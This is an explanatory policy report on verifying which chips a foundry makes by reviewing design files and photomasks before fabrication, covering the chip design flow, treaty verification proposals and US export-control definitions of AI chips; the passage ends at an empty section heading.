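# Inspecting design files and photomasks before fabrication to verify what type of chip a foundry is making

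## How a chip design becomes masks and wafers

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to do the matrix multiplications that train and run AI models. Any law or treaty that limits production of these chips needs a way to tell what a chip factory is making. Watching the factory floor doesn't help much, because AI accelerators and phone processors start as the same blank silicon wafers and often pass through the same machines. Under one proposal, called design review, inspectors examine the chip's design file, or the photomasks that will print it, before the factory processes any wafers. They do this to determine the chip type, meaning whether the rule classes the chip as permitted or restricted.

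Design review works only if the design determines the chip's type and a reviewer can identify that type from the design. The chip's owner must also be able to show the design without revealing trade secrets, and the factory must make its wafers from the design the reviewer saw. These conditions depend on what the files and masks contain and who has them, so this section follows one chip through the process.

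### From circuit code to layout

For most advanced chips, a designer such as NVIDIA or Qualcomm develops and sells the chip, and a separate foundry such as TSMC manufactures it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) gives Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments as examples of firms that do both. In these firms, a design can reach the factory without leaving the company. The paper also describes vendors such as Arm, which license ready-made circuit blocks, and design-service firms, which do some or all of the design work for other companies.

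Engineers first write code, in a language called SystemVerilog, that specifies what each register and arithmetic unit does on every tick of the chip's clock. The design is easier to read at this stage than at any later one, because engineers divide the code into modules and name the modules and signals. The code normally stays with the designer, though much of it comes from vendors that sell processor cores, memory controllers and connections to other devices. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the code in most modern systems-on-chip (processors that combine many functions on one piece of silicon) is custom. A vendor can deliver a block as code that the customer later turns into shapes (soft form) or as finished shapes (hard form).

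Synthesis software converts the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Most components are logic gates, which the software picks from a standard cell library, a catalog of small pre-drawn circuits that usually comes from the foundry. Other software then assigns every gate a position on the die, the single piece of silicon that will become the chip, and draws the metal wires between the gates. The wires run on stacked layers, from about 10 in a cheap phone chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor. The layout is the finished arrangement of shapes on all layers.

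All of this requires the foundry's process design kit, a package of models, cell data and geometric rules for one manufacturing process. Foundries release these kits only under non-disclosure agreements, and according to Wong and colleagues even the closest customers never see the physical recipe behind them. To interpret a layout, an outsider would therefore need access to both the customer's secrets in the layout and the foundry's secrets in the kit.

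A company without its own layout team can hire a design-service firm, which then holds the complete layout. If that firm also places the order, the foundry's recorded customer is not the company that will use the chip.

### Checks and tape-out

The layout has to pass two main checks before the designer releases it. One is design rule checking, which tests the shapes against the foundry's limits, such as how narrow a wire may be, how close two wires may run, and how far one shape must extend past another. At advanced nodes (generations of manufacturing process), the rule manual can exceed 1,000 pages. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair layouts, defines a violation as "a spatial property of the actual layout". The check doesn't depend on what the circuit is for, so a matrix multiplier has to meet the same rules as a video decoder.

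Layout-versus-schematic checking comes closer to function. Software works out which shapes form transistors and which wires join them, extracts a netlist, and compares it with the one the designer meant to build. Recovering a circuit from its shapes is therefore routine, at least for someone with the foundry's rule files. But the check depends on a reference from the designer, and it only establishes that the two netlists match. It is harder to determine how much of a chip's purpose someone could read from the extracted netlist alone.

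The designer runs both checks with files from the foundry. Once the layout passes, the designer exports it and sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out after the reels of magnetic tape that once carried the files. The foundry has its own reason to validate what it receives because, as Reinsch and Junusova point out, it needs to avoid wasting resources on flawed chips.

### What the design file contains

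Design files come in two formats. GDSII, which the software company Calma released in 1978, is still dominant, and OASIS is its modern successor. *From GDSII to Wafer* (Qiao, Luo and Guo, 2026) covers quantum chips, which use the same format as the rest of the industry, and explains how a GDSII file is organized. The basic unit is the cell, a group of shapes. A cell can contain polygons, paths, text labels and references to other cells. For example, a designer draws a memory cell once, and the file refers back to that drawing everywhere the cell appears, which can be hundreds of millions of places on a large chip. One top cell holds the entire chip.

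Every shape also has a layer number and a datatype number, which together link it to a manufacturing step. These numbers are hard to interpret without a table that maps them to the steps of a particular process. An inspector who had only the design file would not know for certain which layers show the transistors and which show the wiring.

The file has no field for the chip's purpose. It does not include the chip's software, which engineers write on emulators while the layout is still under way. It also does not include a clock speed. Manufacturers test each chip after fabrication to find out how fast it can run, then sort the chips into grades, a practice called binning. They also disable defective cores and sell those chips at lower performance, so one layout can become several products. Wong and colleagues note that NVIDIA's graphics processors, which include its AI accelerators, almost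 never ship with every processing unit switched on.

Cells need identifiers and the format allows text labels, so a file might well contain a cell whose name gives away its function. A designer who wanted to hide that function could replace every name with a random string, or flatten the hierarchy of cells into one drawing, without changing any transistors. A reviewer would then start roughly where reverse engineers do. In *Reversing the Clock*, Tommasone, Karadağ and colleagues (2026) worked from microscope images of a finished chip and recovered a netlist with no module hierarchy or signal names.

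A design file runs to gigabytes, while the full definition of one chip and its tests can fill several petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). This difference gives a rough idea of how much the designer keeps.

The submitted file may also be incomplete, because vendors of hard blocks do not always want to give customers the full drawing. The customer can place and wire the block using an abstract version, which shows its outline and the positions of its connections. After tape-out, the foundry merges the full drawing, which it holds under its own agreement with the vendor, into the layout.

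Even so, the submitted file is the earliest thing an inspector could usefully examine. At that point nobody has paid for masks, the designer and the foundry both have a copy, and the repeated cells keep the data compact. But an inspector who looked before the licensed blocks were merged in might find empty rectangles in their place. That could be a serious gap on an AI accelerator, since Reinsch and Junusova give memory controllers as one example of hard blocks.

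### Optical correction

The shapes on the masks differ from those in the design file. Many features on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so diffraction blurs the image, rounding corners and shortening lines. The foundry compensates with optical proximity correction, which distorts the mask pattern so that the blurred image lands where the designer wanted it. Software adds small protrusions at corners and line ends, and places thin bars near some features to sharpen their images. The bars themselves are too small to print. A more expensive method, inverse lithography, starts from the desired image and computes the mask that would produce it. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, report that masks at 7 nanometers and below have been moving from right-angled shapes toward curved ones.

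Correction makes the data much harder to read. According to *MaskOpt* (2025), which presents a dataset of corrected mask shapes, the best mask for a given cell does not carry over to other places on the same chip, because neighboring shapes alter the image. It does not carry over to other chips on the same process either, partly because foundries calibrate the correction chip by chip. A gate that the designer drew once and reused a million times becomes a large number of slightly different shapes, so much of the repetition in the submitted file disappears. Modern layouts also contain trillions of polygons, and Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) lists data size as one of the main difficulties with curved masks.

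The foundry does this work in its own data centers. NVIDIA, which sells software for the purpose, says a typical mask set takes 30 million or more hours of processor time. After correction, other software divides the polygons into rectangles and trapezoids that a mask-writing machine can draw. The final data also include features the customer didn't design, such as alignment marks and test structures in the lanes where a saw will later separate the dies. The customer doesn't need to see any of this, and the corrections reflect what the foundry knows about its own process.

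An inspector could ask for the corrected data instead of the submitted file. The corrected data would be harder to read, but they would include the licensed blocks and be one step closer to the wafer. They can also be checked against the original design. Correction software simulates the printed image and adjusts the mask until that image matches the intended shapes, so the foundry already makes the comparison an inspector would want for its own purposes.

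### Making the masks

A photomask is a quartz or glass plate that carries the pattern for one printing step. Most masks let light through in some places and block it in others. Masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which foundries use for the finest layers, reflect it instead.

About 90 masks is a reasonable working figure for a leading-edge chip. NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator introduced in 2022, takes 89, according to company figures reported by Electronic Design. Most counts for newer processes are partial. TrendForce relays a report that Samsung's 3-nanometer process has 20 EUV layers and that its 2-nanometer process will have a number in the high twenties, with conventional masks for the other layers. Newer processes don't always need more masks, because a single EUV exposure can replace several older ones. A chip has more masks than layers because foundries often split a dense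 layer across two, three or even four masks, each showing only part of the pattern.

Some chipmakers run their own mask shops, and others buy from independent ones, which receive circuit designs in confidence. Photronics, an independent mask maker with eleven plants in Asia, Europe and the United States, describes the process in its annual report, *Form 10-K*. The shop first converts the customer's data into a format for its writing machines. An electron beam or laser then draws the pattern on a blank plate, and technicians develop and etch it. They inspect the plate for defects and check it against the customer's design data, repair what they can, clean it, add a thin protective membrane if the mask needs one, and ship it.

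Customers sometimes require the first several masks within 24 hours of sending the design data, and much of Photronics' revenue comes from orders that ship one day to three weeks after it receives them. Unless a rule imposed a waiting period, a reviewer would have almost no time to inspect the design before the first masks were made.

Finished masks are physical objects in a known place, and the mask shop already has machines that compare a mask with a file. But each mask shows only one layer, or part of one, in corrected shapes, so an inspector who wanted to reconstruct the circuit would have to image dozens of masks and align them. Masks are more useful for checking that the foundry is going to print a design that someone has already reviewed.

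### Wafers and packages

Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it to light patterned by a mask, and develop the coating to leave a pattern of gaps. Etching then removes the material under the gaps. This cycle repeats, first to form the transistors and then to build the wiring above them (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, which sets the maximum size of a die, and the machine steps across the wafer to fill it with copies of the pattern. The first finished silicon typically arrives 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out.

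Those first wafers are the last chance to inspect before volume production. Inspecting them is not strictly inspection before fabrication, but a wafer, unlike any file, is direct evidence of what the foundry printed. If the first batch is small, the foundry has not yet made many chips.

The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Engineers find bugs, change the layout and send the foundry a new file, and each revision is called a stepping. A minor stepping may replace only a few masks in the wiring layers, while a major one usually needs a whole new set, which costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process. Inspectors would therefore review a series of files for each product, and the last one matters most because it goes into volume production.

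Finished wafers usually go to a separate packaging house, which cuts them into dies, tests the dies and encloses the good ones in a protective case. The packaging house needs to know where the contacts are and how to test the chip, but it doesn't need the layout. For AI accelerators, packaging also adds a major component. TSMC packages the H100 itself, mounting the processor beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory built from vertically stacked dies. The processor's design file shows the circuitry that connects to the memory, but not the memory itself.

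Chip packages now also combine multiple dies. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 12 logic dies, and Intel's Ponte Vecchio processor combined 47 active dies from five manufacturing processes. Each distinct die has its own design file and mask set, and may be made at a different foundry. An inspector at any one of those foundries would be looking at a component of the accelerator, and all the parts might first come together at the packaging house.

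## Proposals to inspect designs before fabrication

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have written a good deal about monitoring chip factories (fabs) but less about inspecting chip designs. When they do discuss inspecting designs, it is usually to check something other than chip type.

### What researchers have proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty with an article on chip production. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. The treaty would cap the computation used to train an AI model, so the coalition would need to know where the world's AI chips are.

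Article VI covers newly made chips. A technical body would monitor every facility that makes, or might make, AI chips, and would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data center. AI chip production would stop at any facility where this wasn't possible. Monitoring would "start with fabrication", continue through testing, packaging and assembly, and also cover high-bandwidth memory. The article leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex and doesn't mention design files or photomasks.

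Inspectors would still have to know a chip's type to apply the article. Members could trade non-AI advanced chips among themselves without restriction, but the coalition would track every sale of an AI chip and could cap the number made each year. The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", plus other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and the rest. In data centers, they avoid this problem by measuring the total computing capacity of a group of chips, regardless of how the chips are classified. That doesn't help much in a fab, where the chips haven't yet been assembled into a group.

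Their notes on Article VI are more optimistic. They write that AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips because AI chips have large memory capacity and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits. But they also write that production is hard to monitor because it is difficult to discern a chip's function from "outward characteristics". Both statements can be true if the distinguishing features are inside the chip, which would be a reason to inspect the design, though Article VI does not call for this.

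The notes also include a fallback. If the coalition couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, it could ban all new AI chips. It would still have to monitor some fabs to make sure they were making only non-AI chips or had shut down. The version of the treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same fallback.

Identifying the chip type would matter more under a ban. The main plan would let an inspector who was unsure about a chip track it, but under a ban the inspector would have to decide whether the fab was allowed to make it at all. The fab would still be using the same machines to make phone processors.

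Article VIII of the treaty would also give international reviewers access to some chip designs, because it restricts research, including the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and would require members to make some of that research available for review. The article aims to slow the improvement of AI chips, and the reviews would not show an inspector which design a particular fab was printing.

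Other proposals focus on the fab itself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest inspections to determine the "quantity and nature of chips produced". Inspectors could look for EUV lithography machines and estimate maximum output from the number of machines or the floor area. These checks would show the fab's capabilities, but not which chips it is actually making.

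*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs among its mechanisms. Inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits would establish that a fab has the capacity it claims and is not engaged in "unauthorized production or distribution". The entry on fab inspection does not explain how to recognize an unauthorized chip on the production line.

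Inspectors could also take samples. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining some chips, possibly midway through production, to see whether they contain any hardware that an agreement requires. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a similar check on finished chips. Inspectors would choose chips at random by their unique identifiers, at data centers and storage sites and soon after production, and confirm that nobody had tampered with the required features. In a footnote, Baker considers inspecting the chip-making machines instead, to confirm that they would build in the required features from the start. Baker thought this might be much harder, more disruptive to the fab and more threatening to its secrets. (Baker also discusses "design information verification", but this is a nuclear-inspection term for checking the layout of a building.)

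Sampling finished chips has limits. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that they know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector who takes one chip apart therefore can't be sure about the next one. This is a serious problem for detecting hidden backdoors, since a single altered chip might defeat a monitoring system. It matters less for verifying chip type, because a country that wanted to build a large AI system in secret would need many accelerators, and random samples from the production line would probably include some of them. The bigger drawback is that inspectors can't sample a chip until the fab has made it.

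Three of these works mention designs. Scher and Thiergart write that securing the supply chain could require "mutual evaluation of chip designs", along with tests of finished chips, to confirm that the chips contain the monitoring hardware the agreement requires. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would verify, at fabrication, that hardware "matches expected designs", but they offer it to illustrate the scale of the problem, not as a plan. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list "hardware design attestation" as an open research problem. The task is to determine whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that engineers wrote to describe the circuit.

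All three proposals compare a chip with a design, or a design with a list of required features. None has an inspector examine a design file or photomask to find out whether a chip is an AI accelerator. Reviewing designs to identify chip type borrows from these proposals, but it needs a separate justification.

### The argument for design review

The case consists of four premises and a conclusion:

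1. The design fixes whether the chip is of a restricted type.
2. A reviewer who has the design can tell which type it is.
3. The review can take place on terms that the foundry's customers accept.
4. The wafers that the foundry makes are those of the design reviewed.

Therefore, design review verifies chip type.

Design review can verify only the designs that someone submits. According to Baker's history of nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first built its system around the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Design review similarly can't reveal anything about a fab that nobody has declared. Detecting those fabs would require other methods, such as satellite images, intelligence work and monitoring of the companies that supply chip-making machines.

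Whether a design determines a chip's type depends partly on how a rule defines the type. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in US export controls, which include a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the company markets it for data centers. Marketing, clock speed, and attached memory aren't properties of the layout.

If a customer declares a phone processor, a reviewer might not need to know exactly how fast the chip will run. It might be enough to establish that no version of the chip could exceed the performance limit, even at the highest plausible clock speed and with the most capable packaging. This test would leave some harmless chips in doubt, and a cautious rule would have to treat them as restricted or ask for more evidence.

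Even if a layout contains everything that determines a chip's type, it might be too large or too obscure for a reviewer to read in the time available. The difficulty also depends on who is trying to mislead the reviewer. A company that mislabels a product to win an order might do little to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. Such a government could pay engineers to design an accelerator that looks like something else.

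Unlike the others, the premise about customers concerns whether the review happens rather than whether the reviewer gets the right answer. It is in tension with the premise about reading the design, because a reviewer with the complete layout, the foundry's rule files and the original circuit code would have the best chance of identifying the chip but would also hold nearly everything a competitor might want. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" from companies and governments unless someone finds a way to verify chip production without exposing trade secrets.

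The last premise concerns the foundry more than the customer. Even a perfect review of a phone processor's design doesn't help if the foundry then prints an accelerator from different masks. A customer could cheat by submitting a misleading design, and a foundry could cheat by making wafers from a design that nobody reviewed. A government with power over both could arrange for them to cooperate.

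### Who would do the review

The foundry is the easiest choice of inspector. It already has the submitted file, the rule files needed to interpret it, the drawings of any licensed blocks the customer left out, and staff who understand layouts. Customers already trust it with their designs, so a review by its own staff would expose few new secrets, and it could begin as soon as the file arrived. US export rules already give foundries part of this job.

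The foundry earns money from the orders it would be judging, which gives it an incentive to approve them. A legal penalty could offset that incentive, but only if an outsider could discover a mistake. A foundry also can't provide much assurance about its own wafers, because the foundry itself would have to carry out any mask swap. Its assurances would be even less credible in a treaty between rival governments, because each would suspect the other of giving its foundries instructions.

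A national regulator could demand files, impose penalties and send its own staff to the fab. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for keeping officials constantly present in private facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A regulator could likewise station a few engineers at a fab. They could read files on the foundry's own computers, so that no copies left the building, and then watch which masks went into the machines.

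The designer and the foundry are often in different countries. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. The US government could order NVIDIA to hand over a layout, which might be enough to settle the chip's type, but it would need the cooperation of TSMC, and probably of Taiwan's government, to confirm that the wafers matched the layout. Taiwan's regulator would have good access to the wafers but less power to make a foreign designer explain an unclear design.

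If other countries suspect a government, its own regulator can't reassure them, so the reviewers would have to come from outside. Scher and colleagues have drafted rules for a similar task, reviewing the code for large training runs. Under Article IV of their draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would be present at the training facility, and a run could not start without their written approval. Officials could read code and data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. A treaty could apply the same rules to design files at a foundry.

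The United States and China would probably find inspections of chip designs harder to accept than inspections of data centers. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about sending inspectors into data centers because a person walking through one sees little apart from the equipment they came to examine. Inspectors checking a chip layout would have to examine the secret itself. Few American officials would want Chinese engineers to study NVIDIA's newest processor, and Chinese officials would presumably feel the same way about Huawei's. Taiwan's status would also complicate inspections, though nuclear inspections offer a model for dealing with it. Taiwan is not a party to the main nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

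These versions could be combined, much as in the nuclear system, where governments declare their material and international inspectors check the declarations. The foundry could classify every design, a national regulator could audit the classifications, and international inspectors could look only at designs that met an agreed test or that another government had challenged. Far fewer foreigners would see layouts. The weak point would be the test for selecting designs to inspect.

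### How much work it would be

TSMC reported making almost 12,000 products for more than 500 customers in 2024. Most of these products were probably not new that year. If a typical product stays in production for five years, TSMC would start making about 2,400 new ones a year. If each needs two reviews, one for the first version and one for a later revision, there would be 4,800 files to review a year. If each file takes one person a week, and a reviewer works 48 weeks a year, reviewing TSMC's files alone would take about 100 people.

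For comparison, Baker notes that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, so reviewing everything would be a big but not absurd undertaking. There would also be a backlog of 12,000 existing products when the rule took effect, which would take about 250 person-years to review, again at one week each.

Inspecting a random sample of files may not work as well as the random sampling of chips that Baker proposes. Baker calculates that inspectors could have a 90 percent chance of catching a serious violation by examining between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, even if there were 2.5 billion in the world. The calculation assumes that a serious violation would involve at least 10,000 chips, which gives inspectors many chances to find at least one of them.

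Random sampling works poorly for design files, because a customer needs only one file to make any number of accelerators. If one file out of 4,800 is a disguised accelerator and the reviewer opens half of them at random, the chance of catching it is 50 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the reviewer would have to open 90 percent of the files.

It would be better to exclude designs that are unlikely to matter, starting with the manufacturing process. A customer lays out a chip for one particular process, so the foundry knows which it is without studying the circuit. Die size is also easy to establish, and anyone can confirm it later by measuring a wafer. Neither fact reveals much about how the chip works.

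TSMC's total doesn't separate products by process or die size, so we assume that one product in ten uses a process of 7 nanometers or below, and that one in four of those has a die larger than 300 square millimeters, about a third of the largest area a machine can print in one exposure.

| Designs reviewed | New products a year | Files a year | Reviewers at one week per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All TSMC products | 2,400 | 4,800 | 100 |
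| 7 nanometers and below | 240 | 480 | 10 |
| 7 nanometers and below, with a die over 300 square millimeters | 60 | 120 | 2 or 3 |

If both shares were twice as high, the last row would rise to 480 files and 10 reviewers, which is still a small office. The time saved could go to more careful work. Ten reviewers could spend a month on each of 120 files, which might be long enough to reconstruct what a design's circuits do rather than just read its labels. But a month is a long wait for customers in a hurry to get their first masks, and the review could delay a product by that long unless the foundry made masks and early wafers in the meantime and held back volume production until the review ended.

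A cheater could also design around the filters. An accelerator could be split into several dies of less than 300 square millimeters and joined in the package, as companies already do for commercial reasons. A size limit would therefore need an exception for small dies meant to work in groups, and a reviewer might have to open the file to recognize them. A designer could also use an older process, though the chip would be somewhat slower and use more electricity. Scher and colleagues set their threshold for advanced chips at 28 nanometers, which would cover many more designs than a threshold of 7.

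Foundries could also exempt products made in very small numbers, such as prototypes. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so a violation involving 10,000 of them would take at least 170 wafers. If an agreement were concerned only with violations on that scale, reviewers could ignore a product until its orders approached 170 wafers, as long as the foundry added up orders for similar designs. Scher and colleagues' treaty would set a much stricter limit, requiring monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s. A single wafer of large accelerators could have several times that capacity.

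## What counts as an AI chip

Design review can verify a chip's type only if the design determines the type, and that depends on how "type" is defined. An engineer who calls a processor an AI accelerator usually means that it has a very large number of multipliers and enough memory bandwidth to keep them busy. An export lawyer means that the chip scores above a threshold in a regulation. A sales manager means that the company sells the chip to data centers rather than gamers.

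The same chip can count as an AI chip under one definition but not another. NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090 in 2022 and sells it as a gaming card. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of US export controls, puts the card's computing speed at 5,284.8 on the scale that US regulators use, above their limit of 4,800. The card is also common in academic labs.

A reviewer can't confirm a chip's sales category from its layout, because a company can change how it markets a chip without changing the design. The layout mostly determines what the circuit can do. The legal category depends on the criteria in the law, and only some of the US criteria are properties of the layout.

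### The US definition

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that companies may need a license to export, and entry 3A090 covers AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry. BIS's April 2026 rule, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), changed only a date in one of the entry's notes. The summary of its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes changes to what foundries must presume about a chip but mentions no change to the performance thresholds.

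The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

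Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use short numbers on the same scale as chips that use long ones. For example, 600 trillion eight-bit operations per second and 300 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip can use several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. The total includes every processing unit on the chip but excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in a matrix.

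The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. Nearly all processes at 16 nanometers and below use these transistors, which rise above the silicon surface.

The entry combines the two measures in four ways:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
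| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a buyer could get around the 4,800 limit by buying more chips that are small and efficient. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, except memory that shares a package with a processor when the package's main function is processing.

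Paragraphs a and b don't apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 unless it is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The legal category of a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 therefore depends partly on how it is sold. Two companies could sell identical chips, one as a datacenter accelerator and the other as a laptop graphics processor, and only the first would need a license.

A layout gives the exact die area used in this definition. It also contains the multipliers, if a reviewer can find them, but not the clock speed or the marketing plan. Public sources, by contrast, may give a chip's total performance but not its die area. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran into this when it compiled a list of chips and their licensing status from datasheets and news articles, according to its *A Growing Yard*. Where the area was missing, CSET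 couldn't calculate performance density.

### The same layout at different clock speeds

Suppose a die, roughly comparable to NVIDIA's H100, has 250,000 sixteen-bit multiply-accumulate units and an area of 800 square millimeters. Each unit performs one operation per clock tick, so at 1.5 gigahertz (1.5 billion ticks a second) the die performs 375 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is 2 × 375 × 16 = 12,000, and its performance density is 12,000 / 800 = 15.

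At 0.5 gigahertz, the same die performs 125 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5. At 0.25 gigahertz, its TPP and density halve again, to 2,000 and 2.5.

| Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | If sold for data centers | If sold for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GHz | 12,000 | 15 | Paragraph a | Paragraph a |
| 0.5 GHz | 4,000 | 5 | Paragraph b | Not covered |
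| 0.25 GHz | 2,000 | 2.5 | Not covered | Not covered |

The masks are identical in all three rows. Paragraph a covers the die at 0.592 gigahertz and above, where its density is at least 5.92. Paragraph b stops covering it below 0.3 gigahertz, where its TPP falls under 2,400. A company can set the speed above or below these thresholds after the wafers are finished, typically by setting a limit in the chip's firmware or by blowing tiny fuses on the die during testing.

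BIS requires companies to calculate the rate of operations at the "maximum value theoretically possible", but the next sentence of the definition equates that maximum with the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published materials. On a strict reading of the first requirement, a die that could run at 1.5 gigahertz would have a TPP of 12,000 even if its owner ran it at 0.5. Under the second, a manufacturer that sold a 0.5-gigahertz version and advertised it honestly would report 4,000. TPP therefore normally depends on the datasheet, which describes the product sold rather than the limits of the die.

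Clock speed also matters when regulators add up the TPP of multiple chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, describes a license requirement for chips going to some foreign data centers. The requirement applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals 1,000 of the example dies at 1.5 gigahertz, or 3,000 at 0.5 gigahertz.

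So a chip's design does not determine its type under the US definition, though it may under another. The cases below show which parts of a chip's type come from the layout and which come from the package or from settings chosen later.

### One die, several products

NVIDIA has repeatedly sold the same die in products above and below a US export-control threshold. The original controls, from October 2022, applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so the company introduced the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips in these products as "basically identical" to those in the restricted ones. NVIDIA had slowed the connections between chips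 and, in the H800, 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more to scientific computing than to AI.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced those criteria with the present paragraphs a and b, which don't mention connections between chips. The A800 and H800 then fell under the controls too. NVIDIA's next product for China, the H20, used the same die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which paragraph b would have covered a chip of its density.

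Such settings can make a large difference to a chip's TPP. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The H200 therefore has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, although NVIDIA makes both from the same die design. A reviewer with only the layout could not tell which of the two the foundry's customer intended to sell.

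A chip's category can also depend on its package. In January 2026, the US government began considering applications to sell some AI chips to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 and H200 have the same processor die, but the H200's package has faster memory. A limit between their memory bandwidths would put them in different categories, even though inspectors couldn't tell them apart from the die's layout.

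Under the same rule, an independent US laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment. Applicants must report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, and explain any change in specifications since the model first went on sale. These requirements apply to finished products, which makes sense if officials expect a company to sell the same silicon with different specifications.

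Settings that limit a chip's performance work better in export control than they would in a treaty. If NVIDIA disables units before it ships a chip, a foreign buyer has to undo the change. That may be practically impossible if NVIDIA has blown fuses on the die, though it can be easier if the limit is in software. But a treaty also has to cover governments that control their own foundries. Such a government could get inspectors to approve a die as a slow product, then skip the step that slows it down.

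Treaty inspectors would therefore do better to count every unit drawn in the layout, including those the manufacturer says it will disable. This would usually overstate the speed of an honest manufacturer's chip, because companies disable defective units. For example, NVIDIA enables 132 of the 144 processing clusters on the H100 die, so counting all of them would overstate its performance by about 9 percent. That is small compared with the 6.7-fold difference in performance between the H200 and the H20.

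### Graphics dies

Graphics processors are harder to classify because the same circuits are useful for games and AI. The die in the RTX 4090 also appears in a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, and a data center card, the L40. The workstation and data center cards have twice as much memory as the gaming card, but the memory is on separate chips that the processor's layout doesn't show.

Some of the remaining differences are in software. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA speeds up communication in large clusters by letting a network adapter read and write a graphics card's memory directly. NVIDIA offers it only on its data center products. According to *Whack-a-Chip*, nothing in the hardware prevents consumer cards from using it, and NVIDIA withholds it through its drivers.

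The RTX 4090's layout determines what its processor can do, but Nvidia decides which market the processor serves. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines an AI chip as one "designed primarily for AI computations", so inspectors applying that definition would have to determine the designer's purpose. A die used in both gaming cards and data center cards may not have a single purpose.

The most powerful graphics processors are easier to classify. Del Sozzo and colleagues date the split in memory type to 2016, when NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory in data center processors but kept cheaper GDDR memory in its desktop and workstation cards. The two types need different interface circuits on the processor, so this difference appears in the layout, unlike the amount of memory on the board.

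### Phone processors

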